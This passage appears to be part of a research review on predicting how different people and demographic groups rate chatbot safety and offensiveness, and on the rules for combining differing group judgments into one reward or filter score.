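Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that demographics helped with known raters because the model was using combinations of attributes to recognize individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree, so that description was enough to identify him.

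To test this idea, they compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with raters who had one of the most common combinations. Adding demographics helped most with the raters with unique combinations and brought no consistent or substantial gain for the others. If the model had been learning about groups, raters with common combinations should have benefited too, because the model had ratings from several people with each combination to learn from.

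Another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people with rare combinations of attributes may have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. With only one such person in the data, nobody can tell which of his views other people like him share. This is a serious problem for small intersectional groups, and more training on the same data can't solve it. But this explanation doesn't account for why demographics helped so little for the common combinations.

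The model may also learn something from an ID other than a point of view, such as that someone is strict, avoids the ends of the scale, or doesn't pay attention. Orlikowski and colleagues describe the safety ratings as coming from the 104 people who passed DICES-350's quality checks, but the sizes of their training and test sets add up to the number of ratings from all 123. If they did include the other 19, some of the gain from IDs on that task could come from recognizing careless people, since someone who gives every conversation the same label is very easy to predict.

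IDs did help the model represent disagreement among known raters. For each text, the researchers combined the model's individual predictions into a distribution and compared it with the distribution of people's actual ratings. On texts that divided people, the predictions made with IDs matched the actual ratings most closely. On every task except offensiveness, they were almost as accurate for these texts as for texts on which people mostly agreed.

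### Results that reuse the same raters

A gain from demographics is therefore hard to interpret if the test set contains the same people as the training set. The model may have learned about women, or it may have learned to recognize the particular women on the panel. This problem affects most of the DEM-MoE results described earlier. Such a model can still help a company predict how its regular panel would rate new items, but the result doesn't show that the model can represent women who aren't on the panel.

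*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) argues that earlier research found little benefit from demographics because it used one attribute at a time, and that richer combinations do help. Its model receives attributes such as education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. On a hate speech dataset, the model's F1 score for individual ratings was 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that saw only the text and was trained on majority labels.

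However, all but one of the 2,263 people in the test set were also in the training set. A description with more attributes fits fewer people, so richer combinations would also help more if the model used them to identify individuals. Zhang and Çöltekin didn't test new raters separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the model learned about groups or about individuals.

Much of the gap also depended on the encoder that converted the texts into numbers. With two other encoders, the text-only model scored about 0.70 on hate speech, and the model with demographics scored only about 0.01 higher. On a toxicity dataset, the model with demographics scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher with those encoders.

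### Why other studies found more, or less

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), by four of the researchers behind *Beyond Demographics*, had already found that demographics added nothing to what a model could learn from IDs. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The 2023 study didn't test combinations of attributes, so its descriptions of raters may have been too crude. *Beyond Demographics* did test combinations and reached a similar conclusion.

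Errors in demographic data may also hide some real effects. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* reports that some people in its toxicity dataset gave conflicting details, such as two different age groups. The researchers couldn't always tell whether someone had a birthday or made a mistake, so they used each person's most frequent answer.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographics improved that paper's predictions of individual ratings, while rater IDs made them worse than using the text alone. They don't know why, but suggest that the datasets or model designs may be responsible. An ID may only become useful once the model has seen enough ratings from that person.

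The two most useful pieces of information in *When the Majority is Wrong* were a rater's race and whether they thought toxic comments online were a problem. The second is an opinion about the subject of the ratings rather than a demographic attribute, so it isn't surprising that it helps.

*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) examined when demographics are useful for detecting hate speech. They helped more when there was enough training data, when people agreed about the training texts but disagreed about the test texts, and when the training and test raters were demographically more alike. The paper's model relies mainly on the text and uses demographics mostly when the text leaves it uncertain. The gains came mainly from texts that people disagreed about and texts that the model had low confidence on.

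### Describing a rater by their values

An ID can't help a model predict a new person's ratings, but a few ratings from that person might. Sorensen and colleagues tested this idea with two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, which is a list of values that could explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. The decoder reads this profile and a new item, then estimates the probability of each possible rating.

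The researchers trained only the decoder, using half of the raters and keeping the other half for testing. They also split each person's ratings, giving some to the encoder and having the decoder predict the rest. The system could therefore predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data, provided they had rated a few items first.

They then measured how much different kinds of information about a rater improved the predictions. They trained one decoder with no information about raters and another with, for example, their demographics. The difference between the two decoders' average cross-entropy loss on new raters is the "usable information" in the demographics, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.69 nats when a decoder gives a probability of 0.5 to the rating a person chose.

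On DICES-990, the average loss was 0.668 with no information about the rater, 0.667 with all the available demographics, and 0.563 with up to 16 of the rater's past ratings. A decoder that always gave the correct rating a probability of about 51% would have a loss of 0.668, and a loss of 0.563 corresponds to a probability of 57%.

Here is the usable information, in nats, for the four larger datasets:

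| Dataset | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES-990) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| American opinion survey | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Moral judgments | – | 0.286 | 0.305 |

Past ratings were the most useful, followed by value profiles and then demographics, on every dataset except the opinion survey. The profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings on all four datasets. The highest figure was 94%, on moral judgments, but the "raters" in that dataset are individual values, rights and duties, which should be easier to describe in words than people are.

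A gain of 0.002 nats is small. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a comment toxic, but 70% of a certain group would. Knowing that someone belongs to the group would then improve predictions of their rating by about 0.02 nats. A gain of 0.002 corresponds to a difference of only about three percentage points. The gain from demographics on DICES also wasn't statistically significant. Knowing a single past rating improved predictions by 0.025 nats.

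Using more attributes didn't always help. On hate speech, the importance of religion to a rater provided 0.010 nats of usable information, while all 18 attributes together provided only 0.003. "Usable" means what a particular model learns from the attributes, so a better model might learn more from the same ones.

The opinion survey is different because many of its questions are political. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. So a demographic attribute can be very informative when it is closely related to the question. *Beyond Demographics* doesn't contradict this, because its demographic data cover age, gender, race and education but not political views.

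The quality of a profile depends on the model that writes it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles used in the results above. When two smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles for DICES, the decoder did worse than with no information about the raters.

### Two kinds of safety rater

Sorensen and colleagues also looked for groups of people with similar values. They took 100 of the written profiles and calculated how well each one predicted each training rater's ratings. They then used software to search for a small set of profiles that best predicted the ratings when each rater was matched to the best-fitting profile in the set. A new person joins the group whose profile best predicts their past ratings.

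On DICES, two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information in people's past ratings. Four clusters preserved 88% and eight preserved 93%, both more than the 71% preserved by giving each person their own profile. Matching people to a shared description apparently worked better than writing a new one for each person from a few ratings. On hate speech, two clusters didn't help at all, and eight preserved 46%.

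One of the two DICES profiles describes people with a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, while the other describes people who react strongly to hostility and are sensitive to possible harm. The profiles therefore differ mainly in how strict people are, which fits what Saakyan and colleagues found in DICES. When the researchers used four clusters, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them. In the opinion survey, however, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another was mostly liberal, even though the encoder hadn't received anyone's politics.

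These clusters may not reflect values. The encoder is prompted for values or beliefs that a rater "may have" and is allowed to speculate. If a rater marks every conversation as safe just to finish quickly, the encoder might describe them as tolerant. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several different values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily.

The decoder does respond sensibly to a profile's content. When given two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities for a DICES conversation, Gemini matched them correctly about 95% of the time. This is useful if people want to read a profile and correct it, but it doesn't test whether the profile describes the person accurately.

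### Small differences between groups are easier to see in averages

The groups can have different average ratings despite the weak results for demographics. DEMO's offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN, a dataset introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). In that dataset, Black raters' offensiveness scores were about 0.29 points higher than White raters' on a five-point scale, after adjusting for which comment people were rating.

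*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that age groups differed most clearly on both offensiveness and politeness. One comment called something "still not as scary as autism". Two people aged 18 to 24 gave it a 5 for offensiveness, while most raters aged 45 and over gave it a 1. But one person in their fifties gave it a 5. A model that predicted ratings from age would have been right about most of the older raters but badly wrong about that person.

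Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why studies of individual ratings can miss such differences. Suppose a model predicts that a share *p̂* of a group will find a comment offensive, and the true share is *p*. If we compare the prediction with the average of *n* members' answers, the expected squared error is

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

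where *σ²* is the variance of individual answers. Better knowledge of the group can reduce only the first term.

For example, suppose 70% of the group find the comment offensive and a model predicts 60%. The variance of individual answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If we test the model on one person at a time, its expected error is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A model that correctly predicts 70% would still have an expected error of 0.21, an improvement of about 5%. If we test the same two models on the average answer of 50 people, their expected errors are 0.0142 and 0.0042, an improvement of 70%.

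Wang and colleagues tested this on DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, the dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. The researchers trained four small models with and without each rater's demographics. The version in this table also had to reason about how those demographics might affect the rating:

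| Measure | Text only | Demographics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for individual ratings (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.351 |
| Squared error for groups | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Squared error for the whole population | 0.120 | 0.075 |

As the argument predicts, demographics didn't help predict individual ratings but did help predict averages. Some of this improvement may have little to do with groups, though. The models predicted "yes" or "no" instead of probabilities, and a text-only model gives the same answer for everyone who rated a text, so its predicted share of "yes" answers is always 0% or 100%. If 40% of people find a text offensive, a prediction of 0% has a squared error of 0.16. A model that said "yes" for a random 20% of people would have a squared error of 0.04 without using any information about them.

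The models also estimated directly what share of people would be offended. The text-only models' squared error on this question was 0.045, lower than the 0.075 from averaging individual predictions that used demographics. A useful control would be to give the models made-up details such as zodiac signs, as Schäfer and colleagues did, and check whether the averages improve just as much.

There is better evidence that the models learned something about groups. They also had to say whether a rater's group would find a post more or less offensive than other people. Models that reasoned were better than those that didn't at identifying which groups tended to give harsher ratings. The models had much more trouble identifying the posts on which a group departed from its usual tendency. Prompted models that reasoned about demographics beat chance at this by less than four percentage points, and trained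 models didn't do significantly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested their trained models on datasets not used in training, where recognizing individual raters wouldn't help. Including demographics again made predictions for individuals slightly worse, but for groups it raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.247 to 0.261. The models do seem to learn something about groups that transfers to new people, but not much.

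### Should the unit be the person or the group?

What someone has said before usually predicts their ratings better than the groups they belong to. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found this even though it predicted people's verdicts on social norms from what they had revealed about themselves in Reddit comments, rather than from ratings. Demographics were the most useful kind of self-disclosure, but five of a person's comments, chosen for their similarity, worked better. Using many or all of the person's posts worked worse, so a developer may not need a long record of each person's behavior.

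Relying on past ratings is still a limitation because they aren't available for most of the people an LLM rater would have to represent. Someone who has never rated anything can't be placed in a value cluster, even if their age or gender is known.

The main argument for keeping demographic groups is fairness. Sorensen and colleagues, whose own results favor value profiles, write that demographics can still be important for measuring disparities between groups and ensuring that everyone is represented. An attribute that explains very little of the variation between individuals can still matter a lot when an automated rater makes millions of decisions. Differences between individuals tend to cancel out over that many decisions, but a slight underestimate of how harmful Black people find certain comments does not.

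Value clusters are a poor substitute for this purpose. Each cluster in DICES contains a similar mix of demographic groups, so a developer who checked only the error for each cluster could miss a higher error for Black raters. Clusters are also harder for outsiders to use. People who suspect that a moderation system treats older users unfairly can ask for its error rate by age, but they can't easily ask for its error rate on a cluster that software created from one set of ratings.

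Demographic labels can lead a model to stereotype people by applying a group's average to each of its members. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model correctly predicted that a Canadian would find a post about Canadians offensive. They warn that the model's reasoning may also rely on stereotypes, such as the assumption that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive content. Having the model write out its reasoning makes such assumptions easier to spot but doesn't prevent them.

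Sorensen and colleagues add a moral argument for describing people by their values. People can reflect on their values and decide which ones they endorse, so it may be more justifiable to represent them by those values than by a group they didn't choose, such as their country of birth. This argument is strongest if people write or approve their own profiles, because a profile that a language model infers from someone's ratings is a guess that the person may not agree with.

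Inferring raters' values also reduces their privacy. People who agree to rate comments haven't necessarily agreed to let software record their moral or political beliefs. Clusters lessen this problem because many people share one description. *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests asking raters a few well-chosen questions, which avoids tracking each person's ratings across items. But removing ID numbers isn't enough to make the data anonymous. If a model can identify a rater from age, gender, race and education, a person with access to the data may be able to do the same.

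Developers can predict ratings for individuals and evaluate the predictions by group. They could train a rater on individuals' past ratings, average its predictions for the members of each demographic group, and compare that average with the group's real ratings. The rater would then rely less on stereotypes, and developers could still see which groups' ratings it predicted badly. DIVE looks suitable for this because it has detailed demographics and dozens of ratings from each person.

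## How should differing group judgments be combined into one score?

No rule for combining groups' judgments is neutral, and common rules can select different responses given the same ratings. This is true even if an automated rater predicts every group's view perfectly. A content filter has to pass or block each item, and the usual reinforcement learning methods need one number per response. When the groups' mean ratings differ, a single score must be wrong for at least one group, so someone has to decide for which group an error matters most.

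### Five rules and two answers

Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt or a cautious answer to a question, and three groups rate how acceptable each answer is, from 1 to 5. Here are some made-up mean ratings:

| Group | Share of population | Blunt answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Southerners | 20% | 2 | 5 |
| Islanders | 10% | 2 | 1 |

A population-weighted average counts each group by its size, while an unweighted average of the group scores counts every group equally. A worst-off-first rule picks the answer whose lowest group score is highest. A veto rule blocks an answer if any group rates it below a threshold. A jury rule averages the ratings of a panel whose makeup someone has chosen, for example four northerners, six southerners and two islanders.

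| Rule | Blunt answer | Cautious answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted average | 3.4 | 3.2 | Blunt |
| Equal weight per group | 2.67 | 3 | Cautious |
| Worst-off group first | 2 | 1 | Blunt |
| Veto below 2 | Passes | Blocked | Blunt |
| Veto below 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Neither |
| Chosen jury | 2.67 | 3.67 | Cautious |

Northerners and islanders each gain one point from the blunt answer, and southerners gain three from the cautious one. The population-weighted average selects the blunt answer, mainly because there are so many northerners. Worst-off-first also selects it, because the islanders dislike the cautious answer even more. Equal weighting selects the cautious answer, which helps southerners but gives the islanders their worse option, even though equal weighting is often described as a way to protect minorities. Vetoing any answer that a group scores below 3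 rules out both, leaving everyone without an answer unless the chatbot can write a third.

Under any weighted average, the cautious answer wins only if southerners have more than a quarter of the weight, because they prefer it by three points and everyone else prefers the blunt answer by one. Southerners are 20% of the population, so the blunt answer wins when groups are weighted by size, but the cautious answer wins when groups count equally because southerners then have a third of the weight. Whoever fills the jury's 12 seats decides the outcome by choosing whether to give southerners more than three.

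*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) mentions another option, Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores. Under this method, the blunt answer scores higher, 16 to 15.

### The rule inside ordinary reward training

Ordinary reward training already follows a particular rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. The Borda count of a response *y* is the average probability that a random person prefers it to another candidate response *y′*:

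$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\big]$$

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward. Under these assumptions, training adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the responses in Borda order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. A reward model would therefore favor red, although three of the five people like blue best.

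Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability and ranks divisive responses lower. Critics object that Borda favors bland responses. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, which changes the rule to Copeland's. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. Blue beats both other colors by three votes to two, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning changes the winner from red to blue.

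The Borda winner also depends on which other candidates people compare. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two. This matters because language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates can change the rewards of the other responses.

Comparisons also give little information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone,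 even with unlimited data.

Numerical ratings can avoid this problem. A model that minimizes squared error on ratings learns the average rating, so a three-point preference counts for more than a one-point preference. But that average reflects only the people who supplied the ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimize for society's preferences.

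Sometimes no single score can reproduce the pooled comparisons. Suppose three equally large groups rank responses A, B and C. One ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model can't match all three majorities, because if it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a more detailed internal representation of the responses can expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so a more expressive reward model won't necessarily solve the problem.

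### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how a single reward model treats a minority as its share of the data shrinks. GPT-4 played people from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
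| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the model did worse than guessing for the minority, because it picked the response they liked less more than half the time. Overall accuracy could easily hide this. If we weight the groups by their shares of the data, accuracy is 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1.

Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first learns several reward models by repeatedly assigning each person to the model that best predicts their choices, then retraining each model on the choices of the people assigned to it. It then trains the language model in steps, each using the reward model of the group that currently has the lowest average reward.

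When GPT-4 judged for the minority in three pairs of simulated groups, it preferred MaxMin-RLHF's responses to the original model's 55.6% to 60% of the time. With a single reward model trained on 10:1 data, the figure was about 45% to 46%. The majority did at least as well under MaxMin-RLHF. However, the researchers seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF's reward models on equal numbers from both groups, so the single reward model trained on 1:1 data is probably a fairer comparison. It scored 52% to 54% for the same groups, which reduces MaxMin-RLHF's advantage to between two and eight points.

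A worst-off-first rule also needs information that comparisons don't contain. Comparisons show only the gaps between a group's rewards for different answers, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well but can change which group looks worst off. In the three-group example, we can set every group's reward for the cautious answer to 0 without changing the gaps. The blunt answer then gets 1 from northerners, −3 from southerners and 1 from islanders, so the rule chooses the cautious answer, reversing its earlier choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards are guaranteed to avoid this ambiguity.

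Ratings on a fixed scale, reported separately for each group, record each group's level of satisfaction. But a group that habitually chooses low numbers will look badly off even when it is as satisfied as everyone else, and a rule that prioritizes badly off groups will then favor it.

### Shifting weight gradually

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) tried a compromise between averaging the groups and training only for the worst-off one. They trained small language models to answer survey questions as different groups would, either by predicting the distribution of a group's answers or by ranking the options by popularity. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. Each group's data stayed private. A separate predictor for each group scored the model's answers from 0 to 1, and a central server combined the scores into one reward.

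APPA keeps a running average *h<sub>g</sub>* of each group's past scores and gives groups with lower averages more weight:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1 - h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((1 - h_j)/0.1\big)}$$

If one of two groups has averaged 0.8 and the other 0.7, APPA gives them weights of 27% and 73%. The better-served group still counts, which it wouldn't under worst-off-first. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, APPA returns to a plain average.

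Each cell below shows the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-off group:

| Task and model | Plain average | Worst-off group only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, distribution, Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
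| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

In the second row, training only for the worst-off group raised that group's result by 0.014 compared with plain averaging, but lowered the average across groups by 0.075. In the third row, it didn't help even the worst-off group. Ignoring every other group at each step may waste information that would have improved the model for everyone.

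APPA did best on both measures for countries. Its headline 28% improvement for the worst-off group comes from the first row and is the largest gain over plain averaging. The differences between US groups were much smaller. In one test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, training for the worst-off group had a higher average than APPA (0.823 versus 0.780). The scores measure agreement with the predictors' estimates of each group's answers, so any errors in those estimates affect all three methods.

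### Fairness constraints on the reward

Another approach keeps a single reward model but requires it to fit every group about equally well. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \; L(\phi) + \lambda \cdot C(\phi)$$

*L* is the ordinary loss on people's comparisons, and *C* measures how far the gaps between groups exceed a chosen tolerance. While the gaps exceed that tolerance, training increases the penalty weight *λ*, so reducing them counts for more in updates to the model's parameters *φ*.

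The researchers tested three definitions of a gap between groups. Demographic parity compares the average probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. Equalized odds makes a similar comparison separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. What they call counterfactual fairness compares people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age for an educational chatbot.

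Reward models were trained on PRISM, a set of comparisons with demographic information, and tested on multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some questions are ambiguous, and the right response to them is that the answer is unknown. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, demographic parity reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy barely changed (from 63.9% to 63.2%). Equalized odds reduced the bias score only to 12.96. Bias also fell for a Phi and a Qwen model under all three fairness definitions.

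The baseline was the original language model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fairness constraint. A reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint would have been a better comparison.

This method also tries to make one reward fit all groups equally well, rather than to represent each group's view. A reward that fits every group equally badly would satisfy the constraint. If a model matches 80% of one group's choices and 60% of another's, it can close the gap by matching fewer of the first group's choices. The ordinary loss discourages this but doesn't rule it out. When two groups want opposite things, the model still gives each response the same score for both.

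### Effects on the models trained with the ratings

The choice of raters and the way their ratings are combined both affect the final model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different versions of the data.

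In three comparisons between groups, models trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated the same responses as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than models trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Liberal participants rated responses as less emotionally aware than conservative participants did, as did White participants compared with Black participants. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White people's instead of Black people's, raised emotional awareness by nearly five points.

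GPT-4o mini scored the trained models to determine which were better, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But Alipour and colleagues found that its offensiveness ratings were closer to White raters' than to Black raters'. A similar bias in judging emotional awareness could explain some of the difference between the models trained on White and Black people's ratings.

The way of handling disagreement had larger effects. These are the changes in toxicity compared with the models before fine-tuning:

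| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and they conclude that disagreement contains a useful safety signal. Part of the difference could come from the amount of data, since each response had about three ratings and keeping them all gave the models roughly three times as many examples. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity removed most of the data.

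Averaging is fairer to compare with majority vote, because both leave one label per response. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping all the labels, which suggests that majority vote loses something important, probably the strength of the minority's objections. But the result doesn't show that a developer needs to know which group objected, since an average doesn't record that either. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents people better, since a model that refused every request would probably have very low toxicity.

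### When the strictest group decides for everyone

The main objection to vetoes is that they block too much. Each new group with a veto can only add to what a filter blocks, so eventually the strictest group on each topic decides what everyone may see.

If a veto rule blocks any item that at least one group is predicted to object to, prediction errors add up across groups. Suppose an automated rater has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting that a given group will object to a harmless item, and that its errors for different groups are independent. The rule would then block 14% of harmless items with three groups, and 79% with the 30 intersectional groups in DIVE. Real errors would probably overlap, which would lower these figures, but a filter that gives vetoes to many small groups would still need very accurate predictions for each.

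Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Vetoes also protect people only from content they object to, so they don't help a group that needs something others want blocked, such as frank information about sexual health.

Defenders of vetoes can reply that the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Some over-blocking may be worth it if the majority loses a mildly amusing joke and a minority avoids serious abuse. This argument works best when the harms are severe and the threshold is low enough that ordinary dislike doesn't trigger a veto.

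Developers can also choose a rule between the extremes. Srewa and colleagues build on a family of rules with one adjustable number, *α*:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha r_g}\right)$$

Here *r<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s rating and *N* is the number of groups. As *α* approaches 0, the score approaches the plain average of the groups' ratings, and as *α* becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest group's rating. With *α* = −1, the blunt answer scores 2.34 and the cautious one 1.96. As *α* decreases, the higher-scoring answer switches from cautious to blunt at about −0.38. Someone still has to choose *α* to set the exact compromise.

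### Giving different people different answers

A system that has data on which group each user belongs to can sometimes avoid the compromise. If northerners and islanders get the blunt answer and southerners get the cautious one, the ratings are 4, 2 and 5, the best available for each group.

Researchers measure the cost of a poor rule by its distortion, the ratio between the average satisfaction that the best single policy could achieve and what the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that if each person gives only one comparison, no method that treats everyone alike can guarantee a distortion below

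$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta} + 1}{e^{\beta} - 1}$$

where *β* measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. For *β* = 5, this is about 2.5. A method called Nash learning reaches this limit with enough data. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Standard reward training can do about twice as badly when *β* is large, and much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original one.

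In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the guarantee to every group at once, even when people belong to several groups. Their method learns one policy whose output can depend on the user's groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

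This doesn't help when many people share one result, such as a decision to remove a public post. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that a single policy may be better when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

### Who may choose the rule?

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two questions: how a model should respond to disagreement, and whose judgments should define success. Neither has a purely technical answer, and several parties have some claim to decide.

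*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, so developers usually choose the rule by default. Developers understand their systems and can test a rule's consequences, but Ali and colleagues worry that small groups of developers often set the norms and may exclude other outlooks. They want experts to support democratic participation rather than replace it. Expertise can still matter a lot for safety. In DICES, experts saw harm in many conversations that most of the crowd considered safe, and a purely democratic rule would have passed those conversations.

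Users have the strongest claim to decide when a choice affects only them, such as how blunt their own chatbot should be. Their claim is weaker when other people bear the consequences. For example, someone who enjoys insulting jokes shouldn't decide alone whether a platform shows those jokes to the people being insulted.

A regulator could set a minimum standard for every group, or require companies to publish their rule for combining judgments and each group's results. A regulator would be more accountable to the public than a company, but a product used worldwide would face many regulators, and some governments might use this power to suppress criticism.

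The people a decision harms most have a strong claim too, as the Pell Grant example shows. But someone has to determine who is affected and who speaks for them. This is difficult because people within a demographic group often disagree nearly as much as people in general do.

Publishing the rule lets people challenge it but also makes it easier to manipulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting their preferences, and averages have the same weakness. If northerners rated the cautious answer 1 instead of their honest 3, its average under equal weighting would fall from 3 to 2.33, and the blunt answer would win.

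## How much data is needed, and how can a trained rater be checked?

Measuring a typical difference between two groups on a single item takes about 250 ratings from each group, far more than DICES or DIVE contains, but about 55 people per group can be enough to measure the average difference over many items. A trained rater can pass a test against everyone's ratings combined and still fail for one group. It can also seem to outperform people only because the comparison is unfair.

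### One item at a time

DIVE, the image-safety dataset with 30 intersectional groups, has 31,980 ratings of 1,000 images, an average of 1.07 ratings per image from each group. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the average group rated 936 of the images, which leaves about one image in 16 without a rating from that group.

Suppose ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The standard error of the group's mean, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the mean of everyone in that group, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings:

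| Ratings from the group | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | ±2.4 |
| 7 | 0.45 | ±0.9 |
| 25 | 0.24 | ±0.5 |
| 250 | 0.08 | ±0.15 |

With one rating, the margin covers more than the whole scale. Five ratings can be enough to tell very different items apart. *SHOE* (2026), a paper on scoring models that recognize interactions between people and objects, calculated a standard error of 0.34 for five annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. That error is too large for comparing demographic groups, since even Black and White raters in DIVE differ by only 0.43 points on average.

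The number of ratings needed from each group to detect a difference *δ* is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

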